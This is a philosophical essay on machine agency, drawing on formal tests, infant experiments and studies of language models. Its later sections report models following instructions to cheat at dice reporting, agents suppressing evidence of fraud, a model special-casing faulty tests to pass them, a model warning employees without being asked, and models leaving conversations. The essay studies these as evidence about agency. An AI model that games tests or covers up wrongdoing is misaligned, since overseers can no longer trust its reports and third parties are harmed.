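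Turing saw a puzzle in this. The complete rules for a learning machine determine how it will react whatever happens to it, so those rules never change, and it is unclear what learning could alter. He answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because Congress can pass and repeal laws while the Constitution stays the same. The people who wrote the Constitution didn't set this year's tax rates by choosing how Congress would make laws. Similarly, a programmer who chooses a learning rule hasn't chosen everything that follows from it.

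A system might also make its plan while it runs. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, uses this to distinguish agents from processes: "A process has a program; an agent has a policy generator." A process is a running program, and a policy generator works out what to do from a goal, observations, memory and the available tools. Foster describes a range from fixed procedures to policies with adjustable settings, then planners, and finally open-ended generators. He reserves the word "agent" for systems at the far end of this range, and says automated trading systems carry out strategies that analysts have fixed.

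Suppose the shareholder leaves only the instruction "keep my savings safe". A system of Foster's kind reads the exchange's notices, draws up the plan "sell below 90 unless two exchanges disagree about the price", and follows it on Thursday. The system has both made the plan and carried it out, so even someone who thinks the agent is whoever chose the plan has a reason to count the system as an agent, although the shareholder set the goal.

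Foster's distinction is less sharp than his slogan suggests. He grants that the neural network in such a system is a fixed function once trained. A critic could say that the generator is itself one enormous contingency plan, with an output for every possible input. That is true if "plan" means only a description of what the system would do, as a strategy can describe what a player would do. But if determinism is true, there is such a plan for the clerk too, and it doesn't follow that anyone chose it for her.

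### Responses that nobody wrote down

Suppose engineers train a system on years of market data, adjusting it until its trades make money, and on Thursday it sells at 89. The gramophone comparison fails because nobody wrote an instruction to make that sale. But the engineers did choose the data, the measure of success and when to stop training. Whether they also chose the sale depends on how the training worked.

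If the designers showed the system ten thousand examples of a price of 89, each marked "sell", until it always sold at 89, they chose that response, and training was just a slow way of writing that rule into the program. If they rewarded profit and let the system find its own methods, they compared ways of training it but never compared selling with holding on Thursday's data.

To find who decided on an act, it helped earlier to trace the act back to a point where someone compared the alternatives and the act depended on the comparison. The standing order traces back to the shareholder. Ernie's act traces back to Ernie, who thought about whether to kill his grandmother, although the goddess had earlier decided which zygote to create. The sale by the system that learned to make a profit traces back to the system itself, provided that it forecasts the results of selling and holding as the trading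 program does. If training instead left it with something more like a reflex, perhaps nobody decided to sell, just as nobody decided that people would blink when something flies at their eyes.

Ziff would probably object that such a system compares its options by a standard somebody else gave it. The clerk also judges trades by a standard she got from her employer, but she can come to think it is bad and stop using it, as the mercenary did with his father's values. A system that can't do this may lack something responsibility requires. It is less clear why the system would need this in order to choose between selling and holding, since people seldom question their standards when making such choices.

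## Can observation or experiment tell an agent from a mechanism?

The engineers who trained a trading system to make a profit may not know whether it forecasts the results of selling and holding or just reacts to prices. They may not be able to find out by looking inside it, because a trained network is mostly a very long list of numbers. Some computer scientists have therefore proposed testing whether a system is an agent by watching what it does, or by changing its surroundings and seeing how it responds.

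### Goals and rules as rival predictions

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's idea of explanatory stances into a calculation. An observer records all of a system's inputs and outputs and tries to predict the outputs in two ways. One treats the system as a device, which goes directly from inputs to outputs by some rule, and the other treats it as an agent, which does whatever best serves some goal.

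Let D be the probability of the recorded outputs if the system is a device, averaged over all the rules the observer considers. Let G be their probability if it is an agent, averaged over all the goals the observer considers. If the observer starts out thinking that the two are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent, given the outputs) = G / (D + G).

Orseau and colleagues try this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move can depend only on what is in front of it (six possibilities) and on its last move (four). That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so a device could follow any of 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, exact rules. An agent has one of the four balloons as its goal and takes the best route to it, apart from some mistakes.

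When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, −ln D was 18.16 for a device and −ln G was 11.31 for an agent. Lower figures mean better predictions, and the difference of 6.85 means that an agent was e^6.85, or about 940, times as likely as a device to take that path. The probability that the triangle was an agent was therefore 0.999. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the figures were 18.01 for a device and 37.48 for an agent, so it was almost certainly a device.

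The answer can change with the possibilities the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The figure was 64.49 for a device and 92.14 for an agent that never changes its goal. The lower figure decides the classification, so the triangle is a device if the observer compares only these two. The figure for an agent that occasionally changes its goal was 30.30, so including that possibility makes the same triangle an agent.

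Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call the probability subjective. They also show that the observer can't avoid the problem by considering every rule a computer could follow and giving shorter rules more weight. One of those rules is a program that takes any goal and works out the best way to achieve it. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of that program to the description, however long the observer watches. The observer could also penalise rules that take a long time to compute. But if agents can work out their best moves without a similar penalty, everything may look like an agent, so Orseau and colleagues suggest an extra penalty for complicated goals.

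A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the room close to the setting" describe it about equally simply. By contrast, the goal "win at Go" is much simpler than a mechanical description of the network that picks moves in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. This is true even if the network plays without searching ahead, so Orseau and colleagues would call it an agent although it may never compare the results of different moves. The trading program and a table with the same outputs would get the same probability of being an agent, because the calculation uses only their outputs.

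The probability has little to do with whether the system could have declined. A triangle that moved at random for 100 steps had only a 0.08 probability of being an agent. If its moves were truly random, all four were open to it at every step, whereas the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon may have had no alternative. This doesn't count against the calculation, since a radium atom also has open alternatives and isn't an agent. But a high probability is no evidence that a system passes the could-decline test, at least as incompatibilists understand it.

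### Changing what actions lead to

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) find two other faults in this approach. It doesn't help with very simple choices, because a rule for choosing between two acts is already so short that a goal can hardly shorten it. On Thursday, for example, "sell below 90" and "make money" both predict the sale, so the sale leaves the probability near one half. The approach also uses only what a system actually does, so it can count luck as agency. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it wouldn't adjust if the pipe were wider.

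Their own proposal is that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. To test for this, they use causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Each ordinary variable also has a "mechanism variable", which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. This use of "mechanism" is unrelated to the contrast between agents and mechanisms.

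In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The ordinary arrows run from the mouse's choice to its position, and from its position to whether it gets the cheese. The mechanism variables are the mouse's rule for choosing and the probabilities p and q.

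If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. An experimenter can change p or q, give the mouse enough trials to learn about the change, and see whether it adopts a new rule.

| | Chance of cheese if it heads right | Chance of cheese if it heads left |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 70% | 30% |
| Cheese usually on the left (q = 0.1) | 30% | 70% |
| Mouse usually slips (p = 0.25) | 30% | 70% |

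A mouse that wants the cheese should switch to heading left in both new set-ups. If it does, the experimenter draws arrows from p and q to the mouse's rule. These arrows run opposite to the ordinary ones, from the results of the choice back to how the mouse chooses.

The experimenter can find out what the mouse wants by breaking the links between its choice, its position and the cheese. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse should stop responding to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. If its choice no longer affects its position, the mouse should stop responding to where the cheese is, which shows that it chose based on what its choice would lead to. The experimenter then labels the choice a decision and the cheese the mouse's goal.

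Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure identifies the right decisions and goals under certain assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best policy available, which real mice and people don't always do. Another is that no two agents have the same goal. When a person and a robot helper want exactly the same thing, the procedure wrongly assigns all their decisions to a single agent. This makes it harder to use for telling planners from executors. If the local manager in the entry game wants only what head office wants, the procedure doesn't show that two parties are making decisions.

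### The thermostat and its designer

If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat isn't an agent because it doesn't adapt. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it do adapt when taken together, and Kenton and colleagues count the combination as an agent. They treat most systems trained by trial and error the same way. The training process is an agent, but the trained policy generally isn't, because it stays fixed until somebody retrains it.

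The standing order fits this pattern. If the exchange announced a fee of 3 per share on all sales this week, the order would still sell at 89. The shareholder, who would get only 86 after the fee, might have left a different instruction. This somewhat supports the proposal that the agent is whoever chose the plan, because the shareholder is the one who responds to the consequences of selling.

The trading program's result depends on whether the programmer included fees in its forecast. If so, the program will compare the 86 it would get from selling with the 87.4 it expects from holding, and hold. If not, it will sell as before. So the program may adapt to some changes in the consequences of its actions but not to others.

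The clerk may well sell despite the fee because she was instructed to. But if her employer began to dismiss clerks who followed clients' instructions, she would probably stop entering sales, even if the fee stayed the same. Her reasons for selling concern her job, so an experimenter who changed only what the shareholder earns might wrongly conclude that she is a mechanism. Failing to adapt to one change is therefore weak evidence that a system isn't an agent.

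### Adapting and declining

The adaptation test is better than asking whether a system would have behaved differently in different circumstances, because even the standing order would have behaved differently at 91. The consequences of selling have no effect on the order, as the fee shows. Declining an act seems to require some sensitivity to its consequences, so the test measures something relevant.

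Even if a system acts differently when we change the conditions, that doesn't show it could have done otherwise in the same conditions. When the cheese is usually on the right and the ice is only a little slippery, the mouse may head right every time. If it heads left after the cheese has moved, we learn what it does in a different situation. Wolf's second swimmer would also pass this test. She can't leave the child to drown, but she would stay on the bank if she thought swimming out would put the child in more danger.

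It is hard to design an experiment that tests whether something could have acted differently in the same conditions. Nobody can return the clerk to her exact state at noon on Thursday. An engineer can do this with the trading program by restoring a copy of its memory and data, and if the program is deterministic, it will sell every time. If it includes a truly random step, it may sometimes hold, but that variation might be due to chance, as with the radium atom, so it wouldn't show that the program declined to sell.

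In a post from a series on the causal foundations of safe AI, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues list freedom to choose between options separately from adaptation. They require only that the decision could in some sense go either way, not that it be uncaused or unpredictable. In their example, Mr Jones can water his lawn or not, so they represent his decision as a variable with two possible values. His options are part of the model from the beginning, as they are in stit logic and Cartesian frames, whereas an experimenter can test whether he would water less if somebody replaced the grass with a kind that needs less water.

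### Does the answer depend on the frame?

MacDermott and colleagues add that if the sprinkler broke, Mr Jones would have no agency relative to their model, though he might still be able to walk around his garden. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every measurement of agency is relative in this way. They start from four conditions for agency, based largely on the work of Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each depends on a choice the observer must make first.

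1. **Individuality.** An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. The observer could draw the thermostat's boundary around the box on the wall or include the heater too.
2. **Source of action.** An agent starts its own actions, as a bird does when it flaps its wings, and a wall doesn't when a wrecking ball knocks it over. Whether the thermostat starts the heating or the cold air does depends on which causal variables the observer includes.
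3. **Goals.** An agent has goals or norms that guide what it does. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the room to 20 degrees", so the observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
4. **Adaptivity.** An agent changes what it does in response to its inputs, in order to pursue its goals. The thermostat heats a cold room and not a warm one, which looks adaptive, but it always follows the same rule, which doesn't.

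The second point applies to Kenton and colleagues, who acknowledge that their results depend on the choice of variables. If the modeller leaves out a decision, the procedure may label its effects as decisions instead. Suppose a graph includes the standing order's sale and the shareholder's profit but not the shareholder. If fees went up, the shareholder would rewrite the order, so an experimenter who saw only the order would see its rule change to suit the new fees. The sale would then look like the order's own decision.

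The fourth point matters especially for contingency plans. If an observer describes the clerk's behaviour as one complete plan, with a line for every possible fee and every fault in the data, she doesn't count as adapting either. Nothing adapts under such a description, so it can't be used to tell agents from mechanisms.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. A train passenger's speed depends on whether it is measured relative to the train or to the ground, but once that is specified, the speed has a definite value. Similarly, there is a definite answer to whether the thermostat alone would adapt to the rewired heater, and to whether the thermostat and its designers together would. Many apparent disagreements about thermostats may come from people answering different questions. And as McCarthy and Hayes argued, some ways of dividing up the world are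 better than others.

The third condition is harder to deal with. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour have long known that any behaviour fits a goal that values every outcome equally, so they need another principle, such as preferring simple goals. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose between frames by how useful they are for prediction or explanation, but they leave this open. Their argument is philosophical, and they defer an exact definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work.

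None of the four conditions requires a system to be able to act differently in the same circumstances. A thermostat could have a boundary, start its own actions, pursue a goal and adapt without that ability. Adding the could-decline test as a fifth condition would not remove the dependence on frames, because whoever lists a system's options also has to decide which ones to include.

Later work has built on the adaptation test without settling these problems. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) adopt Kenton and colleagues' definition and require that a system generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when those links change. They grade systems on each requirement. The thermostat only reacts and fails the second and third. Humans get the highest grades, partly because they can imagine what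 would have happened if they had acted differently.

This definition requires a model of outcomes, which brings it closer to the could-decline test, because declining an act seems to require some grasp of the alternative. But Miehling and colleagues base their grades on what is generally known about each kind of system, not on new experiments. The earlier methods are also some way from practical use. Orseau and colleagues tried theirs on a toy grid, and Kenton and colleagues worked through their examples on paper.

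### How people judge

People call things agents without first applying a formal test. In a film that Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made in the 1940s, two triangles and a circle move around a rectangle with an opening. *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction* recounts that most viewers described the movements as human actions in a connected story. The shapes had no options, because the film-makers had planned every movement.

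Infants seem to make similar judgements. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* reports that several studies found self-started movement to be neither necessary nor sufficient for infants to treat something as pursuing a goal. Their judgements may also depend on factors that have little to do with how a system works. In *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, whether infants treated a mechanical claw as having a goal depended on whether it had caused a good or a bad outcome for somebody else.

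In *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?*, Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon (2005) tested whether infants of about five months would ascribe a goal to a box that moved by itself. They wanted to know whether infants first learn about goals from people or also ascribe them to other things from an early age. Experiments like this rely on infants' tendency to look longer at events that violate their expectations (Baillargeon, Scott and Bian, 2016).

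Some of the infants repeatedly saw the box approach one of two objects, while others saw it approach the same object with nothing else there. Then both groups saw two objects, with the old target in a new place, and the box approached either the old target or the other object. According to the summary in *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?*, infants who had seen two objects from the start looked longer when the box went to the other object, while those who had seen only one looked about equally long at both events.

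The usual explanation is that the box showed a preference only when it passed over another object. *The Development of Infants' Use of Novel Verbal Information* gives the same reason for using a one-object condition with a human hand, since a person might reach for a toy just because it is the only one available. This resembles the could-decline test, because the presence of an object the box didn't approach affects how infants interpret its movement toward the other one.

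Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, challenged this explanation. They showed nine-month-olds, in groups of 16, an animated red block that approached a single target. In one group, a wall stood in the way and the block went around it. A second group saw the same movements without a wall, so the detour was pointless. In a follow-up experiment, a third group saw a wall so short that the block didn't need to go so far around. In every group, a second target then appeared, and the block approached either the old target or the new one.

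| What the infants saw first | Average look when it went to the new target | Average look when it went to the old target | Infants who looked longer at the new target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wall that made the detour necessary | 10.8 seconds | 7.4 seconds | 12 of 16 |
| No wall | 5.1 seconds | 6.0 seconds | 7 of 16 |
| A wall too short to need the detour | 7.6 seconds | 9.7 seconds | 8 of 16 |

Only the first group seemed surprised when the block went to the new target, although the block had never had a second target to pass over. Hernik and Southgate conclude that an efficient route can lead infants to ascribe a goal, and that infants then expect the block to keep pursuing it. In their view, infants in the usual one-object condition don't ascribe a goal because nothing about the movement suggests one. The third group's results make it unlikely that infants in the first group treated the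 wall as a target the block had rejected. The groups were small, though, and the difference within the first group was only moderately strong evidence.

In *Theories, evidence and intuitions about infants' attributions of goals*, Hernik and Southgate respond to objections to the interpretation from two pairs of psychologists, Luo and Choi, and Kuhlmeier and Robson. Both pairs think infants naturally see a direct approach to a single object as having a goal. In their view, infants need to see an efficient detour or a rejected alternative only to expect the box or block to keep pursuing that goal. Luo and Choi suggest that infants see the detour as a sign that the block is making an effort to reach its target. Hernik and Southgate reply that infants didn't see the unnecessary detour as a sign of effort, though it was just as long. They agree with Kuhlmeier and Robson that relying on one kind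 of experiment may be unwise, and propose looking for activity in brain areas linked to understanding goals.

*Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* reports that later researchers have continued to find that a single object often isn't enough. That result fits both interpretations. Both sides agree that infants can ascribe a goal to something that has had no second target to choose, but they disagree about whether a direct approach is enough or whether the infant also needs a cue such as an efficient route. A rejected alternative may help infants recognise a preference, but they don't seem to need one to recognise a goal.

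## Do present AI systems have options they could decline?

Unlike a moving block, a chatbot can say that it would rather not answer. Whether this counts as declining depends partly on how the chatbot produces the words.

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that engineers first train to predict the next token, or piece of text, in a huge collection of writing. To write a reply, the model gives every token a probability of coming next, the software picks one, and the process repeats. Suppose a model has to answer "sell" or "hold" and gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the software draws at random, the model will answer "hold" about three times in ten on the same input, so it seems to have a second option in the strictest sense. But operators can change the odds with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of ½, the software squares the probabilities and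 rescales them, so "hold" gets 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.16. At a temperature of 0, it always picks "sell".

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that random sampling makes a model's output less predictable without making the model its author. That seems right, since a radium atom decays at a random time without choosing when. It would also be strange if an operator could give a model the option to decline, or take it away, by changing the sampling temperature. If language models have options, it must be for some reason other than random sampling.

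### The case for

The philosopher Frank Martela argued in 2025 that agents built on language models have "functional free will". ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* explains that this idea leaves aside whether anyone is truly free. Martela tests for goals, alternatives and control, the conditions that List also uses. According to Aalto University, he examined two systems: Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary killer drone with the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft. He thinks both meet all three conditions, because people can't understand such systems or predict what they will do without assuming that they have free will.

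Suppose Voyager needs iron and could either dig where it stands or look for a cave. We can predict its next move better by asking which route looks more promising than by following billions of calculations inside the language model, and this is a good reason to describe Voyager as comparing routes. Gideon Rosen asked List whether a rejected option was really open to the agent, and that question is no easier to answer for Voyager. The drone example adds little, because an imaginary machine has whatever abilities its inventor gives it.

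Voyager's options also seem limited. Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the final goals of AI agents, as a passenger tells a driverless taxi where to go, and that the agents are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. So Voyager may be able to decline the cave but not the game, whereas the clerk could choose both how to enter the sale and whether to enter it at all. Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including planning, learning and autonomy, and allow that even a robot vacuum cleaner has a little.

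### The case against

Keshet disputes whether language models have beliefs and goals, rather than arguing that they lack alternatives. He accepts that free will may be compatible with determinism. He argues that a morally responsible agent must be able to commit itself to what it does, which requires having thoughts that mean something to it and being able to regard its actions as its own. A thermometer that reads 22°C in a cold room is faulty but not mistaken, because the reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's output. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later defend breaking them, without treating either statement as binding.

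He extends this to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They may produce several solutions and pick the most common one, but in his view this is still statistical selection, and nothing in it recognises a reason as a reason. This part of his argument is weaker. Every step in the trading program is arithmetic, yet the program as a whole compares selling with holding. Similarly, a process can consist entirely of predicting tokens and still compare alternatives. To tell whether a particular model does this, one would have to examine how it reaches its answers.

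Keshet also describes training as learning to predict human text, with no sampling. That leaves out a later stage, in which a model generates its own chains of reasoning and engineers reward the better ones (Barandiaran and Almendros 2024, *Transforming Agency*). The model's output therefore depends partly on how well its earlier attempts turned out. The model has learned from more than regularities in other people's writing, though this doesn't show that its words mean anything to it.

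Barandiaran and Almendros concede that language models can comfortably count as agents if reasoning from representations of the world is enough for agency. They deny that it is enough, because an agent has to produce or maintain itself, have norms that come from its own need to keep going, and be the source of its interactions with its surroundings, as a bacterium does. They call ChatGPT an automaton and a "library-that-talks" because it doesn't maintain itself, has nothing at stake if it fails, and mostly reacts to prompts.

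They concede a little on the third condition. Engineers turn a language model into an agent by adding memory, tools, and instructions to plan and check its own work. The system's earlier output then shapes what it does next, so its behavior depends less on the prompt.

None of these conditions mentions options, so someone could accept the whole argument and still think a language model can turn down a request. The could-decline test is closer to the view in van Lier's *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* that an agent is something that things can be "up to". Van Lier questions whether language models are agents, though she doesn't think they lack intelligence.

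### Dishonest instructions

Researchers can test whether a model does what it is told, even if nobody can settle what its words mean to it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) compared how people and machines responded to the same instructions.

In the first part of the experiments, participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned a cent for each spot reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways: writing a rule that gave a number to report for each of the six possible rolls, choosing example data to train the machine, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The rule is a complete contingency plan, one of 6⁶ = 46,656 possible plans.

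| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | About 95% |
| By writing a rule | About 75% |
| By choosing training data | About 50% |
| By setting a goal on the dial | About 15% |

People were much more willing to cheat when they didn't have to spell out the lie. Köbis and colleagues suggest that vague instructions let them avoid feeling dishonest. This complicates the proposal that the agent is whoever chose the plan. A participant who turned the dial to "maximize profit" never chose the plan "report a six whatever you roll", but she could easily guess that something like it would follow, so she can hardly blame the machine alone.

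Next, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary English for a human agent and for a machine. Another 975 people acted as the human agents, and earned more if they complied. Both the people and the machines nearly always followed honest instructions. When the instruction was to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of these requests and Llama 3.3 with 79%, while many of the people reported the true rolls and lost money by it. The results were the same when the researchers gave the machines instructions written for people, or gave people instructions written for machines.

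In a second task, participants reported income that was taxed at 35%, with the tax going to the Red Cross. Machines complied with about 60% of requests to evade the whole tax, down from the first task. Across both tasks, people complied with only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating.

Köbis and colleagues then tried to make the models refuse by adding a message, or guardrail. One message was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, one stated that inaccurate reports are dishonest, and one prohibited misreporting. They put each message either in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, or at the end of the user's request. The prohibition at the end of the request worked best, but it usually didn't eliminate cheating. The guardrails had the most effect on GPT-4, the oldest of the four models.

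The guardrails make it harder to count a refusal as the model's own. A model that reports honestly after reading a prohibition may just be obeying the later of two orders, as the standing order holds once the shareholder has added a line about doubtful prices. The people who refused had no such line to follow; they set the plan aside for a reason of their own and suffered for it. However, a 98% compliance rate is evidence of what a model tends to do, and doesn't show that it couldn't have refused, since a very obedient clerk who could refuse might comply just as often.

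Those four models date from 2023 and 2024. Tests of newer models use different tasks, so they can't show whether requests to lie about dice would still succeed, but they show that models now differ widely in how often they obey. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a chief executive tells an AI agent to cover up fraud and violence. Over ten runs each, GPT-5.2 and o3 always refused, GLM 4.7 always obeyed, and Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok-4 obeyed half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently refused, although it had gone along with nearly all the cheating at dice.

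### Is a trained refusal a way of declining?

Developers train models to refuse many kinds of request. If they drilled the model to give that reply, the refusal is their decision, as with the system trained to trade. It looks more like the clerk's refusal if training produced a model that works out what a request would lead to and turns it down on that basis. People can't tell which happened from the reply alone.

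Whether a model gives reasons seems a poor test of whether it can decline. In the cover-up test, o3 refused in fewer than ten words, while GPT-4.1 always considered the signs of fraud, violence and distress before suppressing the evidence. Stated reasons can also be a poor guide to what a model will do. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models programming tasks in which one test contradicted the specification, so a program could pass every test only by breaking the specification. GPT-5.6 Sol never endorsed taking a shortcut, yet it cheated in 103 of 120 tasks. In 19 of the 103, it explained the conflict clearly. In those 19, it had evidently registered the conflict by the time it reported back, which suggests that it could at least represent the option of reporting the bad test and stopping there.

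Researchers have to be careful about reading choices into such results. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used similar tasks on 44 model versions and counted 1,700 episodes of cheating and 940 honest ones. In 982 of the cheating episodes, the program contained a special case for the faulty test's input. That is hard to do by accident, but the count explicitly measures rule-breaking, not intent.

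Consistency is another kind of evidence. In 240 of the tasks in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated at any of three levels of pressure, and they reported the contradiction 238 times. If a slight change of wording had made them cheat, that would have suggested they were reacting to particular phrases. But the standing order is also perfectly consistent, so consistency is only weak evidence that a refusal is based on what the request involves. Inconsistency counts against this, although people's answers also often change with the wording of a question.

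Sensitivity to consequences is probably the best of the three. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record fits the idea that it considered how much harm it would do, since covering up violence is much worse than overstating a die roll. The lower compliance with tax evasion, which cost a charity money, fits too. But Köbis and colleagues suggest that compliance may have been lower there because the task invoked well-known norms. A model could have learned that "tax" and "fraud" often precede a refusal without working out who would suffer.

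An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the request the same and changing a distant fact. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to delete an old file. In one version the file is a duplicate, and in the other a document elsewhere on the computer shows that it is the only record of a patient's allergies. If the agent refuses only in the second version, and does equally well in many unfamiliar cases, it is very unlikely that its designers chose each refusal in advance. They would have chosen how to train the agent, but the agent would have made the comparison itself. Like the adaptation test, this still wouldn't show that the agent could have done otherwise in the same circumstances.

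In the cover-up test, GPT-5.2 not only refused but always tried to warn other employees in the building, which the chief executive hadn't asked it to do. A clerk who did this would be acting on her own judgement, but the model might have learned in training to raise an alarm. Developers have reason to worry about this kind of initiative when the motives are worse, since a system that can reject a bad plan for its own reasons might also reject a good one. In its summer 2026 tests, Anthropic (2026) distinguished harmful compliance, in which a model does what a user wrongly asks, from agentic misalignment, in which it pursues a motivation of its own.

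### A way to leave the conversation

Developers train models to refuse, but until recently they had little reason to train them to walk away. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, gave models a way to leave, or "bail", in three forms:

- a tool that the model could call;
- a special word that it could write;
- a message, inserted after its reply, that asked whether it wanted to continue or switch to a new conversation.

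Ensign and colleagues had three models with publicly available weights continue real conversations between users and chatbots. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method, though the researchers think the true range is more like 0.06% to 7%. Models left up to four times as often when the earlier replies came from a different model, for reasons that remain unclear. For one model, about 22% of the apparent exits under the third method came from confusion, such as treating the question about leaving as another text to translate.

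They also wrote 1,630 test prompts, called BailBench, and ran them on many more models. The median rate of leaving the conversation was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for models with public weights. Most of the prompts ask for something harmful, but models sometimes left for other reasons, such as a disgusting topic or a user who had correctly pointed out a mistake.

Leaving and refusing were partly separate. In up to 13% of the real conversations, a model left without having refused anything. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's training, tended to make models refuse less and leave more. With some jailbreaks, the estimated share of BailBench cases in which a model would comply but still choose to leave rose from 2% or less to 34%.

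Nobody had deliberately trained the models to leave, so these exits are less likely than refusals to be a plan that a designer chose. They could still be a side effect of other training, in which case nobody chose them. The prompts that made a model leave also varied a lot with the method, which one would not expect from a settled wish to get away. Ensign and colleagues reply that human preferences are often unstable too, and they leave open whether the models have an underlying desire to leave.

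A more basic problem with treating the exits as declining is that, under the standard wording, the models were told truthfully that their answer would not affect the conversation. A model that "left" was therefore stating a preference, not ending the conversation.

Some chatbots have been able to end conversations. Microsoft's Bing could do so in 2023, but Ensign and colleagues trace this to an automatic filter and to instructions to stop when a conversation became confrontational. When a separate filter ends the chat, the language model hasn't declined anything. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) describes a feature that leaves more of the decision to the model. Claude may end a chat if the user asks it to, or as a last resort when it has repeatedly tried to redirect the user and there is no hope of a productive exchange. It must not do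 so when someone may be in imminent danger. Anthropic introduced the feature after tests in which Claude showed a consistent aversion to harmful tasks and tended to end abusive conversations when it could.

These instructions aren't a complete contingency plan, because they don't specify when hope has run out. Claude has to apply a standard that nobody has spelled out, like a submarine commander whose letter reads "Use your own judgment". A trained model could do this by weighing the conversation or by reacting to familiar signs of abuse, and we can't tell from the instructions which it does. A journalist tried to provoke an exit for The Decoder's article *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, but Claude kept chatting. This single attempt is weak evidence, because the feature is meant for extreme cases.

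### Moral status and consent

Anthropic offers the exit as a precaution that takes little effort, and says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status. Moral status is different from responsibility, since people can wrong a baby even though it isn't responsible for anything. So even if Keshet's argument is entirely correct, people might still be able to wrong a language model.

Some philosophers think agency could be enough for moral standing. Shelly Kagan defended this view in a 2019 book on animal ethics, and a 2024 report on AI welfare by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues treats a sufficiently robust kind of agency as a possible route to moral status, alongside consciousness. On this view, a being with its own aims has something to lose when others frustrate them, even if it doesn't feel the loss. Nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is conscious, but if the view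 is right, people could have duties to one without that proof.

Peter Singer argued in 1975 that only a being that can suffer or enjoy things has interests, so kicking a stone can't harm it. On this view, a system could plan for years, refuse requests and protest when someone switched it off, and still have no interests if it felt nothing.

Having options does little to settle the dispute over whether anything can matter to a being that has no experiences. A chess program compares thousands of moves and rejects nearly all of them, but few people would think they had wronged it by closing it mid-game. Those who think things can matter to such a being therefore need a richer kind of agency, perhaps one in which the agent reflects on its own aims and cares whether it achieves them. Barandiaran and Almendros would reply that present models have no aims of their own to reflect on.

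Ensign and colleagues present the exit as a step towards extending norms of voluntary consent to AI, though they doubt whether consent makes sense for language models. A person's staying can be a sign of consent if they understand what they are staying for and can leave without a heavy penalty. A model that stayed in the 2025 experiment can't have consented in this way, because leaving would have changed nothing. Claude's exit is real, but its staying is only slightly better evidence of consent. If an employer lets staff leave a meeting only after several failed attempts to calm an abusive client, nobody can infer from their staying that they didn't mind the first hour.

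Training makes such inferences even harder. Ensign and colleagues warn that training a model to be helpful may suppress the signals that would otherwise lead it to leave. Developers can also measure and adjust how often a model leaves. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses BailBench as a measure of welfare, with 59 harmless prompts on which a well-behaved model should never leave, which is a sensible check for false alarms. But if a developer trained a model until it never left any conversation, its staying would be no better evidence of consent than Beth's approval of her new life after the dean had her brainwashed.
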